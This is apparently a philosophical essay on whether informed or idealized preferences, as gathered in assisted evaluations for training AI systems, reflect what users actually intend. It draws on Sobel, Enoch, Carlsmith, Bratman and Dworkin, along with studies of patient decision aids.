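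Colors show how such a revision might work. One can hold that a scarf is red because of how it looks to people and still ignore how it looks under a yellow street lamp. People might settle on daylight as the standard because it lets them tell more shades apart and because buyers and sellers can both find some, even though it does not reveal a redness that would exist without viewers. Informed desires could have a special status for similar reasons of convenience. It would then matter a great deal whose reasons these were, and they might not be the user's. A developer could prefer informed verdicts because they vary less from day to day or are easier to defend to a customer. Those are reasonable aims, but they give Mira no reason to think she was wrong about draft A.

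### Wanting the option as it is

Sobel's main reply is that Enoch overlooked the best justification. The testers in Sobel's ice cream example are trying to get something right, namely how each flavor tastes to the person, which is a fact before she prefers any of them. They don't need a prior view about which flavor she likes best or ought to like best. They could run the test double-blind, with nobody knowing which flavor its designer hoped would win.

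On this view, an informed preference combines information with a desire. The information tracks what the options are like, so it makes sense to improve it, just as with the watch. The desire then makes one option better for her, and nobody corrects the desire itself. Sobel thus responds to Enoch's dilemma, which seemed to leave subjectivists with nothing for an improved desire to be accurate about. It can be accurate about ordinary facts, such as what would happen and how it would feel, so Sobel does not have to assume that anything is good independently of desire.

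Sobel still has to explain why a desire formed in this way should have authority. A subjectivist starts from the idea that something benefits a person if she wants it, so it matters whether that thing is what she wants. The woman who longs to marry her sweetheart has pictured years of easy companionship, which the marriage would not bring. Sobel admits that we can still sensibly say that she wants the marriage. But she would lose this desire if she understood the marriage accurately, so he concludes that in a sense it is not really *for* the marriage. People make the same distinction when they get something they asked for and realize that they never really wanted it.

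This also explains why more information does not always give a preference more authority. When Mira liked draft A, she took it to be a book whose chapters fit together. Learning of the contradiction corrects that belief, so Sobel's reasoning supports her new verdict on that point. She learns little about what the book is like to read from hearing that critics find its style dated, and hearing it could change her mind by embarrassing her. If it does, her new preference is no more a response to the book itself than her old one was.

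Enoch also argued that subjectivists should start from actual desires. He took Railton's requirement that a person's good not be "intolerably alienating" to demand a link with people as they now are. Sobel finds this demand too strong. A person who has never tried butter pecan ice cream but would love it need not feel that someone who gives her a bowl is forcing an alien good on her. Travelers ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask on the grounds that the answer might give them new desires. People can also feel alienated from desires they do have, as when someone who has quit smoking still craves cigarettes, so counting every actual desire would not guarantee the connection Enoch wants.

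Enoch did not accept this reply, and *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* returns to the observation that philosophers who base values on people's responses usually count only some of those responses. Sobel has described a real difference between two groups of desires, but it is less clear that the difference gives one group the power to make things good. Someone could agree that the informed desire fits the marriage better and still ask why fitting its object should matter so much, when subjectivists usually say that a desire counts because of whose it is and how much that person cares.

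Gibbard's honest civil servant illustrates the worry. A vivid picture of what a bribe could buy would make his desire more responsive to its object, so Sobel's reasoning seems to favor the bribe. Sobel could answer, much as Brandt could, that the picture leaves out the rest of a corrupt official's life, but this reply depends heavily on the forecast being complete. Sobel accepts that an idealization loses this rationale to the extent that it cannot provide a perfect forecast, and his own earlier objections suggest that nobody could provide one for choices between whole lives. The difficulty arises even with a first kiss, because a person who remembers many kisses cannot experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Sobel's justification is therefore much stronger for a choice about ice cream than for Nora's choice about the convent.

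### Doing without the informed self

Some subjectivists avoid the problem by giving informed desires no special authority. Sobel discusses a proposal by Donald Hubin, who counts only the desires people actually have for things for their own sake, and uses information to find out how to satisfy them. On this view, the person in the ice cream test already wanted a flavor she would enjoy, and tasting showed her which one it was. When someone is disappointed to get what she thought she wanted, her disappointment is evidence that she had no underlying desire for it, but not the reason she had none. Mira's case would be equally simple if she wanted a consistent book for its own sake. Her present desire would then count against draft A, and we would not need to ask what an ideal Mira would prefer.

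Enoch also objects to Hubin, because counting only some actual desires needs a justification too. Sobel uses this objection to show how extreme Enoch's starting point is. That starting point would have to count even the thirsty man's desire to drink the bleach, and few subjectivists would recognize that as their view.

Lin (2021), in *Philosopher Spotlight*, a survey of his own work, also holds that subjectivists can define wellbeing by a person's favorable attitudes without requiring these to be the attitudes the person would have if fully informed or fully rational. He rejects subjectivism himself, because he thinks nearly all existing versions have implausible implications for the wellbeing of newborn infants. He is inclined to think that several things are good for people, at least one of which does not depend on their attitudes. But he expects another to be something like getting what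 one wants or achieving one's goals, so whether a person's actual or idealized wants should count remains an open question for him too.

The hardest cases for this approach involve people who have learned to want little. A woman who grew up under an oppressive regime may sincerely want only the few freedoms she has, and fulfilling that desire seems too low a standard for her wellbeing. Many philosophers take such cases as a reason to ask what she would want under better conditions. Lemaire (2020), in *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace her attitudes by appealing to ideal conditions. He thinks the most natural subjectivism without idealization can explain why her wellbeing should not be restricted to fulfilling those adapted attitudes, and he concludes that her case counts against idealizing. If he is right, we can criticize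 what a person has settled for without treating an imaginary version of her as the authority on her life.

Dorsey thinks critics and defenders both go wrong by overlooking that idealization can play very different roles in a subjectivist theory. He argues that subjectivism at its core does require idealized attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. The examples so far contain more than one role. Information helps the thirsty man with the bleach satisfy a desire he already has. In the pineapple example, it gives Sobel a desire he lacked, for a fruit he has never tasted. In the civil servant's case, vividness may replace a settled attitude with its opposite. An argument that justifies information in one of these roles need not justify it in the others, and a developer who uses the bleach example to defend a change of taste is relying on the easiest case.

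### Advice that the actual person cares about

Mira might accept that a version of her who had read every novel ever written would prefer B, but answer that she doesn't care what that person prefers. Rosati's *two-tier internalism*, as Sobel describes it, allows for this answer. It looks to the desires a person would have under idealized conditions, but only if she finds those conditions authoritative, at least when she is sober and aware. The actual person at her ordinary best therefore has a say in which idealized version of herself to trust as an advisor.

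Suppose Mira, well rested and in no hurry, thinks that a reader who has noticed a book's contradictions is better placed to judge it. She then already recognizes a reason to defer to the judgment she would make if she had noticed them. If she doesn't think the same of a reader who has memorized the reviews, she has no such reason to defer to the judgment she would make after memorizing them, however much more that judgment takes into account. Sobel would resist Rosati's proposal, but he thinks it does more than deferring to actual desires to keep a person's good from alienating her.

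Rosati's condition gives the fourth premise of the developer's argument a more modest basis. The informed verdict has authority over Mira because she grants it, and only for the kinds of information she would want taken into account. She can be wrong about a particular book and still decide what would show her to be wrong. But it is unclear what the condition implies when people have no settled view about whom to trust.

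### Carlsmith's difficulties

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that his best guess about the nature of value had been something like this kind of subjectivism, on which a thing is valuable relative to a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. He had come to doubt that the idealized version could serve as an authoritative standard. He suggests that the standard appeals to people partly because they confuse it with the simpler task of correcting mistakes about means. In one of his examples, Alfred takes his new puppy to the park to make it happy, but the puppy is really a robot without feelings. Alfred is making a factual mistake about what the trip achieves. In another, Harriet has a sadistic desire to see her co-worker fail and wishes she did not have it. Harriet may know all the facts, so someone who says that the ideal Harriet would be free of spite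 is siding with one of her desires against the other, not correcting a factual mistake.

Such conflicts might be easy to settle for a machine. Carlsmith imagines a robot called Clippy, whose programmers have written the goal of making as many paperclips as possible into a particular place in its code. One could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and check that the goal was still there. But one could also read the goal directly, so idealizing Clippy would reveal nothing more about what it values. Carlsmith assumes that people have no such place in their minds. Their values are tangled up with their beliefs and habits. The idealization was supposed to work out what those values are, so it cannot include the instruction "inform this person without changing her values".

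He illustrates the danger with a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He now regards the novel as a form of brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had shown him a more compelling way to live. One could try to exclude any influence that would have worked whatever its message, such as a speaker who could persuade his audience of anything. This would not exclude the novel, which works because of what it says, and it might exclude some ordinary attachments, such as people's attachment to the town they grew up in, since most would have become attached to a different town if they had grown up there.

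Carlsmith then asks how anyone could choose the right idealization. Full information is a less neutral standard than it seems, because a fully informed person may still have to choose between conflicting values, and her conclusions may depend on the order in which she learned things. She would also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light for reasons he cannot explain to the original. The actual Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies. The larger mind tells him that this would be a terrible mistake, and he sees no clear way to determine whether it has understood something precious or has simply become alien.

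Perhaps his own attitudes could select the procedure, as Rosati's condition suggests. He sees three difficulties with this. First, people may be as divided about how to reflect as they are about everything else. Second, it is unclear why Harriet's wish to be rid of her spite should outrank the spite merely because it is a desire about a desire. Third, if her present views about reflection settle the matter, she can never be mistaken about them, yet people sometimes abandon a method of thinking because it would have made them give up something they cherish.

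The alternative is to let the *idealized* person's attitudes select the procedure, which is circular because those attitudes depend on which procedure is used. Some procedures would produce a person who approves of them, but that is too easy a test. Anyone who could brainwash a person into caring only about paperclips could probably also make them grateful for it. Adding supervision doesn't solve the problem either. If ten copies of a person reflecting for a thousand years would give a good verdict, a hundred copies might catch mistakes the ten missed, and one could always add more.

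Carlsmith allows that most reasonable procedures might give roughly the same result, or at least agree on some things. For example, he thinks it unlikely that many of his possible ideal selves would devote their lives to eating bricks. Such agreement gives less support in a close comparison between two competent novels.

Carlsmith's remaining worry is about passivity. Suppose someone believes that she should do whatever she would do with full information, and then receives full information. If she asks what she should do, the answer is whatever she would do in her situation. But she would try to do what she should, so she will go round in this circle forever unless she is willing at some point simply to choose. Carlsmith concludes that people partly create their values by choosing, and that an idealized self is best understood as an advisor whose advice each person may accept or reject. A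 friend of his was distressed that his own ideal self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend would be free to reject that self and the process that led to it.

This conclusion challenges the fourth premise more strongly than Rosati's condition does. Rosati would let Mira recognize an authority before learning its verdict on her drafts. On Carlsmith's view, she can hear the informed verdict, understand how she would have reached it, and still decline to adopt it without making a mistake. But his view still allows that people can be mistaken about means. Alfred is wrong about the robot whatever he chooses to become, and much of what assistants tell users concerns means.

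### Which verdicts have something to track

Whether a program has a bug does not depend on what its user thinks of it. Suppose someone needs a program to alphabetize a list of names. She glances at the output and approves it. The assistant then shows her that the program puts every name beginning with a lower-case letter at the end, so "de Vries" comes after "Young". Her second verdict is more accurate than her first, so the watch rationale applies. This holds whether or not subjectivists can answer Enoch, because nobody thought that her approval made the program correct.

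Even so, the assistant cannot look up what the user wants the program for. If the program also removes repeated names, that is a bug if the list records donations and a convenience if it is for printing invitations. Her purpose sets the standard, and once she has one, her verdict on the program is a judgment about whether it meets that standard. The watch rationale applies to her verdict but not to her purpose. An assistant that persuaded her to print invitations instead of recording donations would have changed her purpose without finding a bug.

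Whether a novel's ending is the one the user wants may have no answer independent of her judgment, though sometimes it does. If Mira asked for a happy ending and misread the last page, she can be wrong about whether she got one. She can also be wrong in predicting that she will still like the ending when she rereads the book next year, since that depends on how she will react then. But if she has no settled aim and is deciding, as she reads, whether she wants the heroine to come home, her decision makes it the ending she wants. Sobel's reasoning still gives her grounds to make sure she has understood the page, but once she has, there is no further fact about what she wants that a better-informed Mira could get right.

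### A game for a birthday party

Most real outputs mix these elements. Suppose Ravi asks an AI system to make a small computer game for his daughter's seventh birthday, and it produces two versions. In the first, the children rescue a dragon, who flies away at the end. In the second, the dragon stays for cake. Ravi watches a recording of each and prefers the first. His assistant then tells him that the first version crashes when two players jump at the same moment, and that the dragon never comes back, although the cheerful music had made Ravi think it would. It adds that a seven-year-old might well cry at this, and that most games for young children end happily. Ravi changes his mind and picks the second version.

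The crash is a plain case of tracking. Ravi wants eight children to be able to play, and the first version would have failed them whatever he thought of it. The dragon's departure fits Sobel's account. Ravi had liked an ending in which the dragon returns, and neither version has one, so his old preference was not really for the game in front of him. The prediction about tears also tracks a fact, since his daughter either will cry or won't. But it is up to Ravi whether crying would count against the game, and he may think a good sad story is worth a few tears. The last remark adds nothing to his understanding of either version. On Rosati's condition, it could give his new verdict authority only if Ravi, at his ordinary best, wanted the customs of other games to guide him.

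The developer could separate some of these by asking Ravi to suppose that the crash had been repaired. If he goes back to the first version, he was right to reject it while it was faulty, but he wasn't objecting to sad endings, and a system that learned from his verdict to write happier ones would have learned the wrong thing. If he stays with the second version because he now knows that the dragon leaves for good, his new preference is better than his old one by Sobel's test. If he stays with it only because he has heard what other games do, neither the watch test nor the ice cream test favors his later preference over his earlier one, and he would have to decide whether he wants his daughter's game to be like the others.

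## Why an informed preference may not be what the user intends

Suppose Ravi learns that the dragon leaves for good and then decides he wants a happy ending, and that nobody could fault this new preference. It may still not be what he intended when he asked for the game. Perhaps he intended nothing about the ending and only wanted eight children to have an hour's fun. The developer's argument starts from the claim that the target is what the user intends, and its fifth premise is that a fully informed verdict expresses that intention. But a verdict is a preference, and people often prefer one thing while intending another.

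### How intentions differ from preferences

Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that people are planning creatures who often settle in advance what they will do. For this reason, he thinks some philosophers are mistaken to explain an intention as a combination of desires and beliefs. Bratman (1987) develops his account of planning into a theory in which intentions are elements of partial plans.

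Two weeks before the party, Ravi is choosing between a computer game and a magician for the children, and he slightly prefers the game. This preference settles nothing, so if he prefers the magician tomorrow, he will have nothing to undo. Once he decides on the game, he stops comparing it with the magician and starts asking who could make it and how eight children will share two controllers. He also rules out options that don't fit, such as spending the same afternoon at a swimming pool. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) gives plans these same roles of settling practical issues, raising problems about means, and filtering the possible solutions. Ravi's plan doesn't yet include details such as whether the game will have dragons. A review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains that Bratman considers such gaps normal.

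On the Thursday before the party, a colleague shows Ravi a video of a wonderful magician. Ravi now thinks the children would enjoy the magician a little more, so his informed preference has changed. He still keeps to the game, because he promised it in the invitations and he doesn't reopen every decision when he learns something new. On Bratman's account, someone who has adopted a plan needs a special reason to give it up. If a developer asked Ravi that day which entertainment he would rather have, the developer would learn his informed preference but would be wrong to treat it as his intention.

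Ravi may have reason to keep his plan even if he would rather have the magician and could still book one, though this could look like stubbornness. *Rational Planning Agency* (2017) examines whether people who reflected on the norms of planning, including the norm of keeping plans stable, would still endorse them. Part of the case for these norms is that people have limited time and attention, and that plans help them organize their lives with others. A father who reconsidered after every video might never hold a party. Some news should still make Ravi reconsider, such as learning that the game's flashing lights could endanger a guest with epilepsy. If he then books the magician, he is acting on a new intention, not one he had all along.

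### Gin, petrol and a change of heart

Correcting a belief can also leave an intention unchanged. In *Internal and external reasons*, the philosopher Bernard Williams imagines a man who wants a gin and tonic and is about to mix it from a bottle that he thinks contains gin but that actually contains petrol. Williams finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink it, although his desire and his false belief would explain why he did. On Williams's rule, a desire gives someone no reason to act if it exists only because of a false belief, or if the person is wrong to think that the action would help satisfy it. Which condition applies here depends on how we describe the desire. The man wants to drink what is in this bottle only because he thinks it is gin. His desire to drink gin doesn't depend on the mistake, but this bottle won't satisfy it.

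The man intends to have a gin and tonic. Once somebody tells him the bottle contains petrol, he puts it down and looks for another. A bartender who noticed the mistake and used gin instead would have given him what he ordered, even if nobody told him about the petrol.

Now suppose that the bottle does contain gin, and a friend truthfully tells the man what drinking is doing to his liver. He no longer wants gin and asks for water. This may well be a better choice. But if a bartender had silently served him water before that conversation, because he would have wanted it had he known about his liver, the bartender would not have served what he ordered. The man still wanted gin then, and water would not have fulfilled any intention he had. His later preference for water replaced his original intention, so it doesn't show what that intention was.

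The example of the two bartenders suggests a test for assisted judgments. An informed verdict passes if someone who acted on it before giving the user the information would have carried out what the user had set out to do.

A defender of the fifth premise could find some support in Williams, who counts loyalties, projects and habits of evaluation among people's motives, as well as desires. He also thinks that deliberation can add or remove motives. For example, people may lose their desire for a plan when they imagine more concretely what it would involve. The drinker presumably cared about his health already, so his request for water came from an existing motive, and he may have had a reason to avoid gin without knowing it. But having a reason to avoid gin is different from intending to avoid it. Most people have motives that conflict with their plans, and when they adopt a plan they decide,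 for the time being, which motives to act on. A developer who counts every existing motive as part of the user's intention has changed targets, as one would expect from Gabriel's distinctions between possible targets.

Dropping a project does sometimes reveal what the person intended. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) describes a proposal by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley that a desire has both an object and a condition under which it applies. For example, someone may want an ice cream later if he still feels like one. If he no longer feels like one, the condition fails and his desire is canceled rather than frustrated. Intentions can have conditions too. If the drinker had intended to have gin only as long as it did him no serious harm, the news about his liver would cancel that intention by showing that its condition had failed.

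An observer can't easily tell whether a plan depends on a mistaken belief or only began with one. *Desires Based on False Beliefs* (2010) describes a man who wants Joe to suffer whatever the facts are, although he acquired this desire only because of a belief about Joe. Joe's suffering would satisfy him even if the belief were false. The case is unusual, but many people keep up a hobby they started because of a misunderstanding. Similarly, a user's project may have begun with an error without depending on it.

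### Four things Tomas might learn

Tomas has decided to open a bakery and asks an AI system for a business plan he can carry out for 80,000 euros. The system writes two plans, and an assistant helps him compare them. What the assistant tells him can be relevant to four things.

| What the information bears on | What the assistant tells Tomas |
|---|---|
| whether the output meets his condition | the first plan leaves out the tax on equipment and would really cost 95,000 euros |
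| which means serve his end | electric ovens would bake the same bread for less than the gas ovens in the first plan |
| how to complete his unfinished plan | the first plan has no tables, and bakeries with a few tables earn more in his town |
| whether his end is worth having | a baker starts work at three in the morning and sees little of his children |

Suppose any one of these facts would change Tomas's verdict. The missing tax gives the developer the strongest case, because it puts the first plan over a limit Tomas set himself, whether or not he ever finds out. If he rejects the plan for that reason, his verdict is nearly conclusive evidence of what he intended.

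Tomas also has conditions that he never mentioned. *Getting what you want* (Grant and Phillips-Brown, 2019) discusses Millie, who wants to drink milk, though spoiled milk would not satisfy her desire. Similarly, Tomas didn't ask for premises with running water, but a plan without it would fail to give him what he asked for. The fact that he would have rejected such a plan if he had known isn't enough to show that running water was part of his intention, because he would also have rejected both plans if he had known about the early mornings. How he describes the problem is better evidence. If there is no running water, he says that the plan is bad and asks for a corrected one. When he hears about the early mornings, he has no complaint about the plans, but he reconsiders whether to be a baker.

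If Tomas cares about gas ovens only because they bake bread, the preference he would form after learning more about the means is good evidence of his intention. It is weaker evidence if he wants gas ovens because his father used them, since the ovens are then part of what he is trying to achieve. Information about means can also mislead him about how his plans fit together. Suppose the cheapest premises for his bakery are in a market hall where every trader has to open on Sundays, and he has promised to spend his Sundays with his mother. An assistant that mentions only the low rent could lead him to prefer the market hall, even though it conflicts with his promise. He would drop that preference as soon as he read the lease.

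The tables are different because Tomas's plan didn't cover them. Williams gives the example of someone who wants entertainment and has to decide what would make an evening entertaining. Tomas hears about the extra income, imagines his regular customers talking over coffee, and decides to have tables. He now intends to open a bakery with tables, but this morning he had no intention either way. His verdict is excellent evidence of his new intention but hardly any evidence of an earlier one.

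Tomas did nothing wrong by filling the gap in his plan, since the decision was his to make. The problem arises when a developer treats that decision as if it revealed what he had already wanted. The reward model learns to give higher scores to plans with tables, and the next system includes tables when his cousin asks for a plan for her own bakery. She may never notice that she could have decided whether to have them. Tomas's earlier intention still limits how he can complete his plan. A café that buys its bread from a factory would not be a version of the bakery he meant to open, even if he came to like the idea.

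The early mornings bear on whether opening a bakery is worth it for Tomas. If they lead him to keep his present job, he has abandoned his intention, unless he had always meant to open a bakery only if he could still see his children in the evenings. If he then gives both plans low scores because he no longer wants a bakery, the reward model will learn to give competent bakery plans low scores, even though they are good responses to what he asked for. That won't help the next user who wants to open a bakery. The assistant may still have been right to mention the hours, and Tomas may always be grateful that it did.

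Mira's request for a good fantasy novel left much more open than Tomas's request. The contradiction probably violates a standard she already had, but the remarks about originality and the bereaved may lead her to decide what she will count as good. The less a user has decided beforehand, the more of her informed verdict consists of decisions she makes during the evaluation.

### "You would have agreed"

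A developer could accept all this and still argue that Tomas would have agreed to tables if he had known the facts. Perhaps that is enough to let a system act in his name, even though he didn't intend to have them. In *The Original Position*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticized a similar argument in Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked which principles people would agree to if they didn't know their own talents and ambitions, and he seemed to treat their imagined agreement as a reason to apply those principles to actual people. Dworkin answered that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all", rather than a weaker kind of contract.

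In one of Dworkin's examples, two people playing poker find in the middle of a hand that the deck is one card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he is about to win. The first player says the second would certainly have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed the possibility before the game. Dworkin thinks this adds nothing to the argument. If throwing in the hand is fair, it is fair whether or not the second player would have agreed to it. And if he would have agreed only because he badly wanted to play, he can say he was lucky that nobody asked.

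In another example, a man doesn't know on Monday that his painting is valuable and would have sold it for $100. On Tuesday he finds out what it is worth. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. The court would be holding an informed man to the choice he would have made in ignorance. Assisted judgment does the reverse, but this raises much the same problem. Suppose a woman would sell her painting if she knew its price, but she still doesn't know. A friend with a key to her house isn't entitled to sell it for her. The friend should tell her what it is worth and let her decide.

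Mira's agreement is real during the evaluation, when she hears the four remarks and chooses draft B. It becomes hypothetical when developers use the system she helped to train. That system writes books like B because informed readers would prefer them, but it writes them for readers who have heard none of the remarks, and for Mira on other occasions. Dworkin's objection applies here. If the book is better because its chapters are consistent, that is a reason to write it this way, and the readers' imagined agreement adds nothing. The developer has only that imagined agreement to rely on if the book is better only by standards the readers have never adopted.

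If a hypothetical contract is not a contract, then perhaps a desire that someone would have if informed is not a desire, and satisfying it gives nobody what they want. The facts that would produce the desire may still be reasons for the person to choose the thing, but then the argument rests on those facts rather than on the desire. *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (Murphy, 1999) defends the view that people's actual desires count, against the full-information accounts that most desire theorists had come to accept.

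The parallel is imperfect, because people make contracts to bind themselves but do not form desires for this purpose. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's objection has force only where actual consent would matter. Few people think that the duty not to harm others unnecessarily depends on anyone's consent, so a theorist can use hypothetical consent to explain this duty without claiming that it binds people as a signature would. Similarly, a philosopher can define a person's good by hypothetical desires without claiming that anyone has authorized anything. The objection is stronger against a developer who claims to act on a user's behalf, because actual consent matters to whether the user has authorized this.

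Enoch, who questioned why philosophers idealize desires, gives hypothetical consent a limited defense. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), he considers an unconscious woman who needs a blood transfusion and would have consented to it. He argues that the transfusion could be permissible because she would have agreed to it, whether she is afraid of death or wants to finish a philosophy paper, and that the doctor need not know her reasons. He is replying to the objection that her reasons for consenting, such as her love of life, alone justify the treatment. Similarly, a substance's solubility in water can explain something even if we don't know which of several physical structures makes it soluble.

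Enoch compares her with a second unconscious patient, a committed Christian Scientist who would refuse blood for religious reasons. Surviving may be just as good for this patient as for the first, but Enoch is sure that treating the two is morally different. A third patient would refuse only because of a fear of needles, which he regards as foreign to him. Enoch thinks it is permissible to treat this patient while he is unconscious. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent can matter when it reflects commitments central to who a person is.

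He then distinguishes two concerns that are both called autonomy. *Nonalienation* is the concern that people's lives should follow their deep commitments. *Sovereignty* is the concern that certain decisions should be theirs to make. For example, his daughter sometimes refuses to pass him the salt because she worries about his health. None of his deep commitments is at stake, but how much salt he eats is for him to decide, and what he would have decided under other conditions is irrelevant. Hypothetical consent can therefore satisfy the concern for nonalienation but not sovereignty.

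If Tomas specifies gas ovens and the system plans for electric ones because it predicts that an informed Tomas would prefer them, it treats him much as Enoch's daughter treats her father. If Tomas left the choice open, the same prediction would be a sensible way to make it. Enoch describes a case between these two. A composer seems to have made a slip in her score, and someone who corrects it may be respecting her decision about the music. If she is present and insists that it isn't a slip, that person might still try to persuade her, but can no longer claim to respect her decision by changing the score.

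Hypothetical consent is most convincing when nobody can ask the person. Enoch describes a bystander who can't warn someone about a dangerous bridge, because they share no language and the interpreter hasn't arrived, and so holds the person back. Once the interpreter arrives, the bystander should explain the danger and let go. An AI system writing a business plan can usually ask about the tables in one sentence, so predicting the user's answer does little to justify acting without asking. An AI system writing a novel cannot ask about every adjective, but for choices this small, a prediction may be good enough evidence of what the user would accept, and a mistake does little harm.

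### When the user intends to defer

The developer's best reply is that people's intentions are often less definite than the objections require. When Mira asks for a good novel, she may mean one that is good by standards she would accept if someone pointed them out. If so, her reaction to the remark about originality is part of what she asked for, just as a diner who asks for whatever is best today has ordered the turbot if it is the best dish, even if she never thought of it. On this reading, the informed verdict can express Mira's intention even when it rests on considerations new to her.

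This reply also avoids Dworkin's objection. Stark distinguishes hypothetical consent from actual consent about a hypothetical situation. A promise to drive a friend to the airport if the friend's car is still at the garage is a real promise, even if the situation never arises. A deferential intention works the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* describes a similar defense of Rawls, in which I agree to let someone represent me for certain purposes and am then bound by what my representative accepts for those purposes. My agreement is actual, even though I let someone else decide what it covers.

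The reply succeeds only if the user really has such an intention. Rawls, in a passage that Dworkin quotes, says that people in fact accept the conditions of his imagined agreement, and adds that if they don't, philosophical reflection might persuade them to. This addition shifts the basis of the argument from people's actual views back to what they would agree to. A developer argues the same way by saying that Mira intends to defer to her informed judgment, or would intend to if someone explained the advantages of doing so.

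A user's words can be direct evidence of what she intends. If she writes "surprise me" or "you know more about this than I do", she is leaving decisions to the assistant. Her habits are also evidence, for example if she asks a well-read friend to choose her books and rarely overrules him. The evidence is stronger still if she asks the assistant, before she knows what it will say, to check for originality as well as errors, because she chose the standard without knowing which draft would best meet it.

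Mira's change of mind after the remarks is only weak evidence that she had intended to defer to such considerations, because she would also have changed her mind if the remarks had simply given her a new taste. Her agreement to take part in assisted evaluation doesn't show this intention either, since she may have agreed for the money. Silence can express consent only where people understand it that way, and few users of an AI system would expect a short request to give the system final authority over what counts as a good novel.

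Even genuine deference has limits. The diner who lets the waiter choose the fish has not let him decide that she should skip dinner to save money. Tomas might gladly let the system choose the ovens, and perhaps the tables, while assuming that the result will be a bakery. Deference therefore supports the fifth premise fairly well for means and for some of the gaps in a plan, but much less for a judgment that the whole project was a mistake, unless the user had asked whether it was worth doing.

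People can also come to defer in ways that weaken their consent. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) discusses a patient who agrees to risky surgery because everything around her, from school lessons to films, has taught her that only productive lives are valuable. She does consent, but one might feel that her consent is not completely effective. A user is in a milder version of the same position if she defers to an assistant because years of advertising have led her to believe that it understands her better than she understands herself.

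A developer who wants to know how far Mira defers to others' judgment could ask her before she hears any remarks, since what she learns from them may change her answer. She might say that the assistant should correct every contradiction and may choose a style, but that she wants to decide how the book ends. If news about a bereaved reader then makes her prefer draft B, the developer can record her new preference but cannot claim that she had left the ending to anyone else's judgment.

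## What happens to people's judgments when they are given help

Developers who train on assisted judgments are predicting how help affects people's judgments, and researchers have tested parts of that prediction. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where the best treatment often depends on what the patient cares about. For example, a researcher might give a booklet about knee replacement to a man who is deciding whether to have the operation. The researcher can later check whether he knows the risks, whether his choice fits what he says matters to him, or whether he is still content with it a year later. He might do well on one of these measures and badly on the others. He could know every risk but choose the operation only to please his daughter, or know almost nothing about it and still be very happy with his new knee.

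### Patient decision aids

A *patient decision aid* sets out a medical choice, gives evidence about the benefits and harms of each option, and helps patients work out how much those benefits and harms matter to them. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (2024), a review from the medical research network Cochrane, combines the results of 209 randomized trials involving 107,698 participants. The trials covered 71 decisions, such as whether to have cancer screening or joint surgery. They compared decision aids with usual care, which could mean general information or nothing.

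| What researchers measured | Result with a decision aid | Trials | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 12 points higher out of 100 | 107 | facts |
| Accurate idea of the risks | 1.94 times as likely | 25 | facts |
| Feeling uninformed | 10 points lower | 58 | the patient's own impression |
| Feeling unclear about personal values | 8 points lower | 55 | the patient's own impression |
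| Choice in line with informed values | 1.75 times as likely | 21 | the patient's stated values |
| Regret about the decision | no difference | 22 | later endorsement |

The reviewers have high confidence in the results on knowledge, so we can safely say that this kind of help informs people. They have only moderate confidence in the result on values, which matters more for assisted judgment.

That result also depends on what researchers count as a good choice. In *Does a decision aid improve informed choice in mammography screening?*, Reder and Kolip (2017) randomly assigned a sample of 7,400 German women aged 50 to receive either a decision aid or the standard brochure. The main outcome was informed choice, which combined a woman's knowledge of screening, her attitude towards it, and whether she intended to go or had gone. On measures of this type, a woman makes an informed choice if she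 knows enough about screening and either favors it and goes, or opposes it and stays away. A woman who favors screening and goes, but knows little about it, has acted on her attitude without making an informed choice.

A combined score can therefore rise just because people know more. Suppose, as an invented example, that 90% of patients choose in line with their attitudes whether or not they are well informed, and that a decision aid raises the share who know enough from 40% to 70%. The share who make an informed choice then rises from 36% to 63%, or 1.75 times as many, although choices fit attitudes no better than before. Decision aids may well improve the fit too, but we can't tell by how much from the pooled ratio alone.

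Researchers have measured the fit between values and choices far less often than knowledge. Among 86 decision-aid trials, *Establishing the effectiveness of patient decision aids* lists 59 cases in which researchers tested knowledge but only 13 studies that reported whether choices agreed with values. Six of those 13 used a combined measure, the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice. When researchers measure the fit by itself, they may find little room for improvement. The review *Effectiveness of Interactive Digital Decision Aids in Prenatal Screening Decision-making* includes only one study that did so. In that study, 94.2% of participants with the aid and 92.7% of those without it chose in line with their values, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

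Even when a choice fits someone's values, it may fit only the values they held before getting help, or only those they held afterward. According to *Effectiveness of a decision aid for colorectal cancer screening*, earlier studies had found that people's attitudes to screening became less favorable after they read a decision aid. If a woman favors screening, then reads the aid, turns against screening and declines it, her choice conflicts with her earlier attitude but agrees with her later one. Researchers who measure her attitude after she reads the aid will record a success, but only by assuming that the later attitude is the one that counts. Mira's developer makes the same assumption by recording only her final verdict.

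The colorectal trial, which took place in Denmark, had a different result. The decision aid did not measurably change knowledge or attitudes, yet more people went for screening. The knowledge test may have been too easy to show any learning, since 49.2% of respondents scored six or seven out of seven before they saw the aid. But most people favored screening from the start, so the aid may have just reminded some of them to do what they already intended. If so, it helped them carry out an intention without giving them a better-informed preference.

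*Operationalizing and Measuring Informed Choice in Health Care* (Sprosen, Re and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 systematic reviews of how researchers measure informed choice and found no agreement on the method. In one review, 72% of the measures compared patients' values with the option they said they would choose, and only 17% with the treatment or screening they actually had. In another, 80% used what patients actually had. Someone who plans to be screened but never goes could therefore count as having made an informed choice in one trial but not in another.

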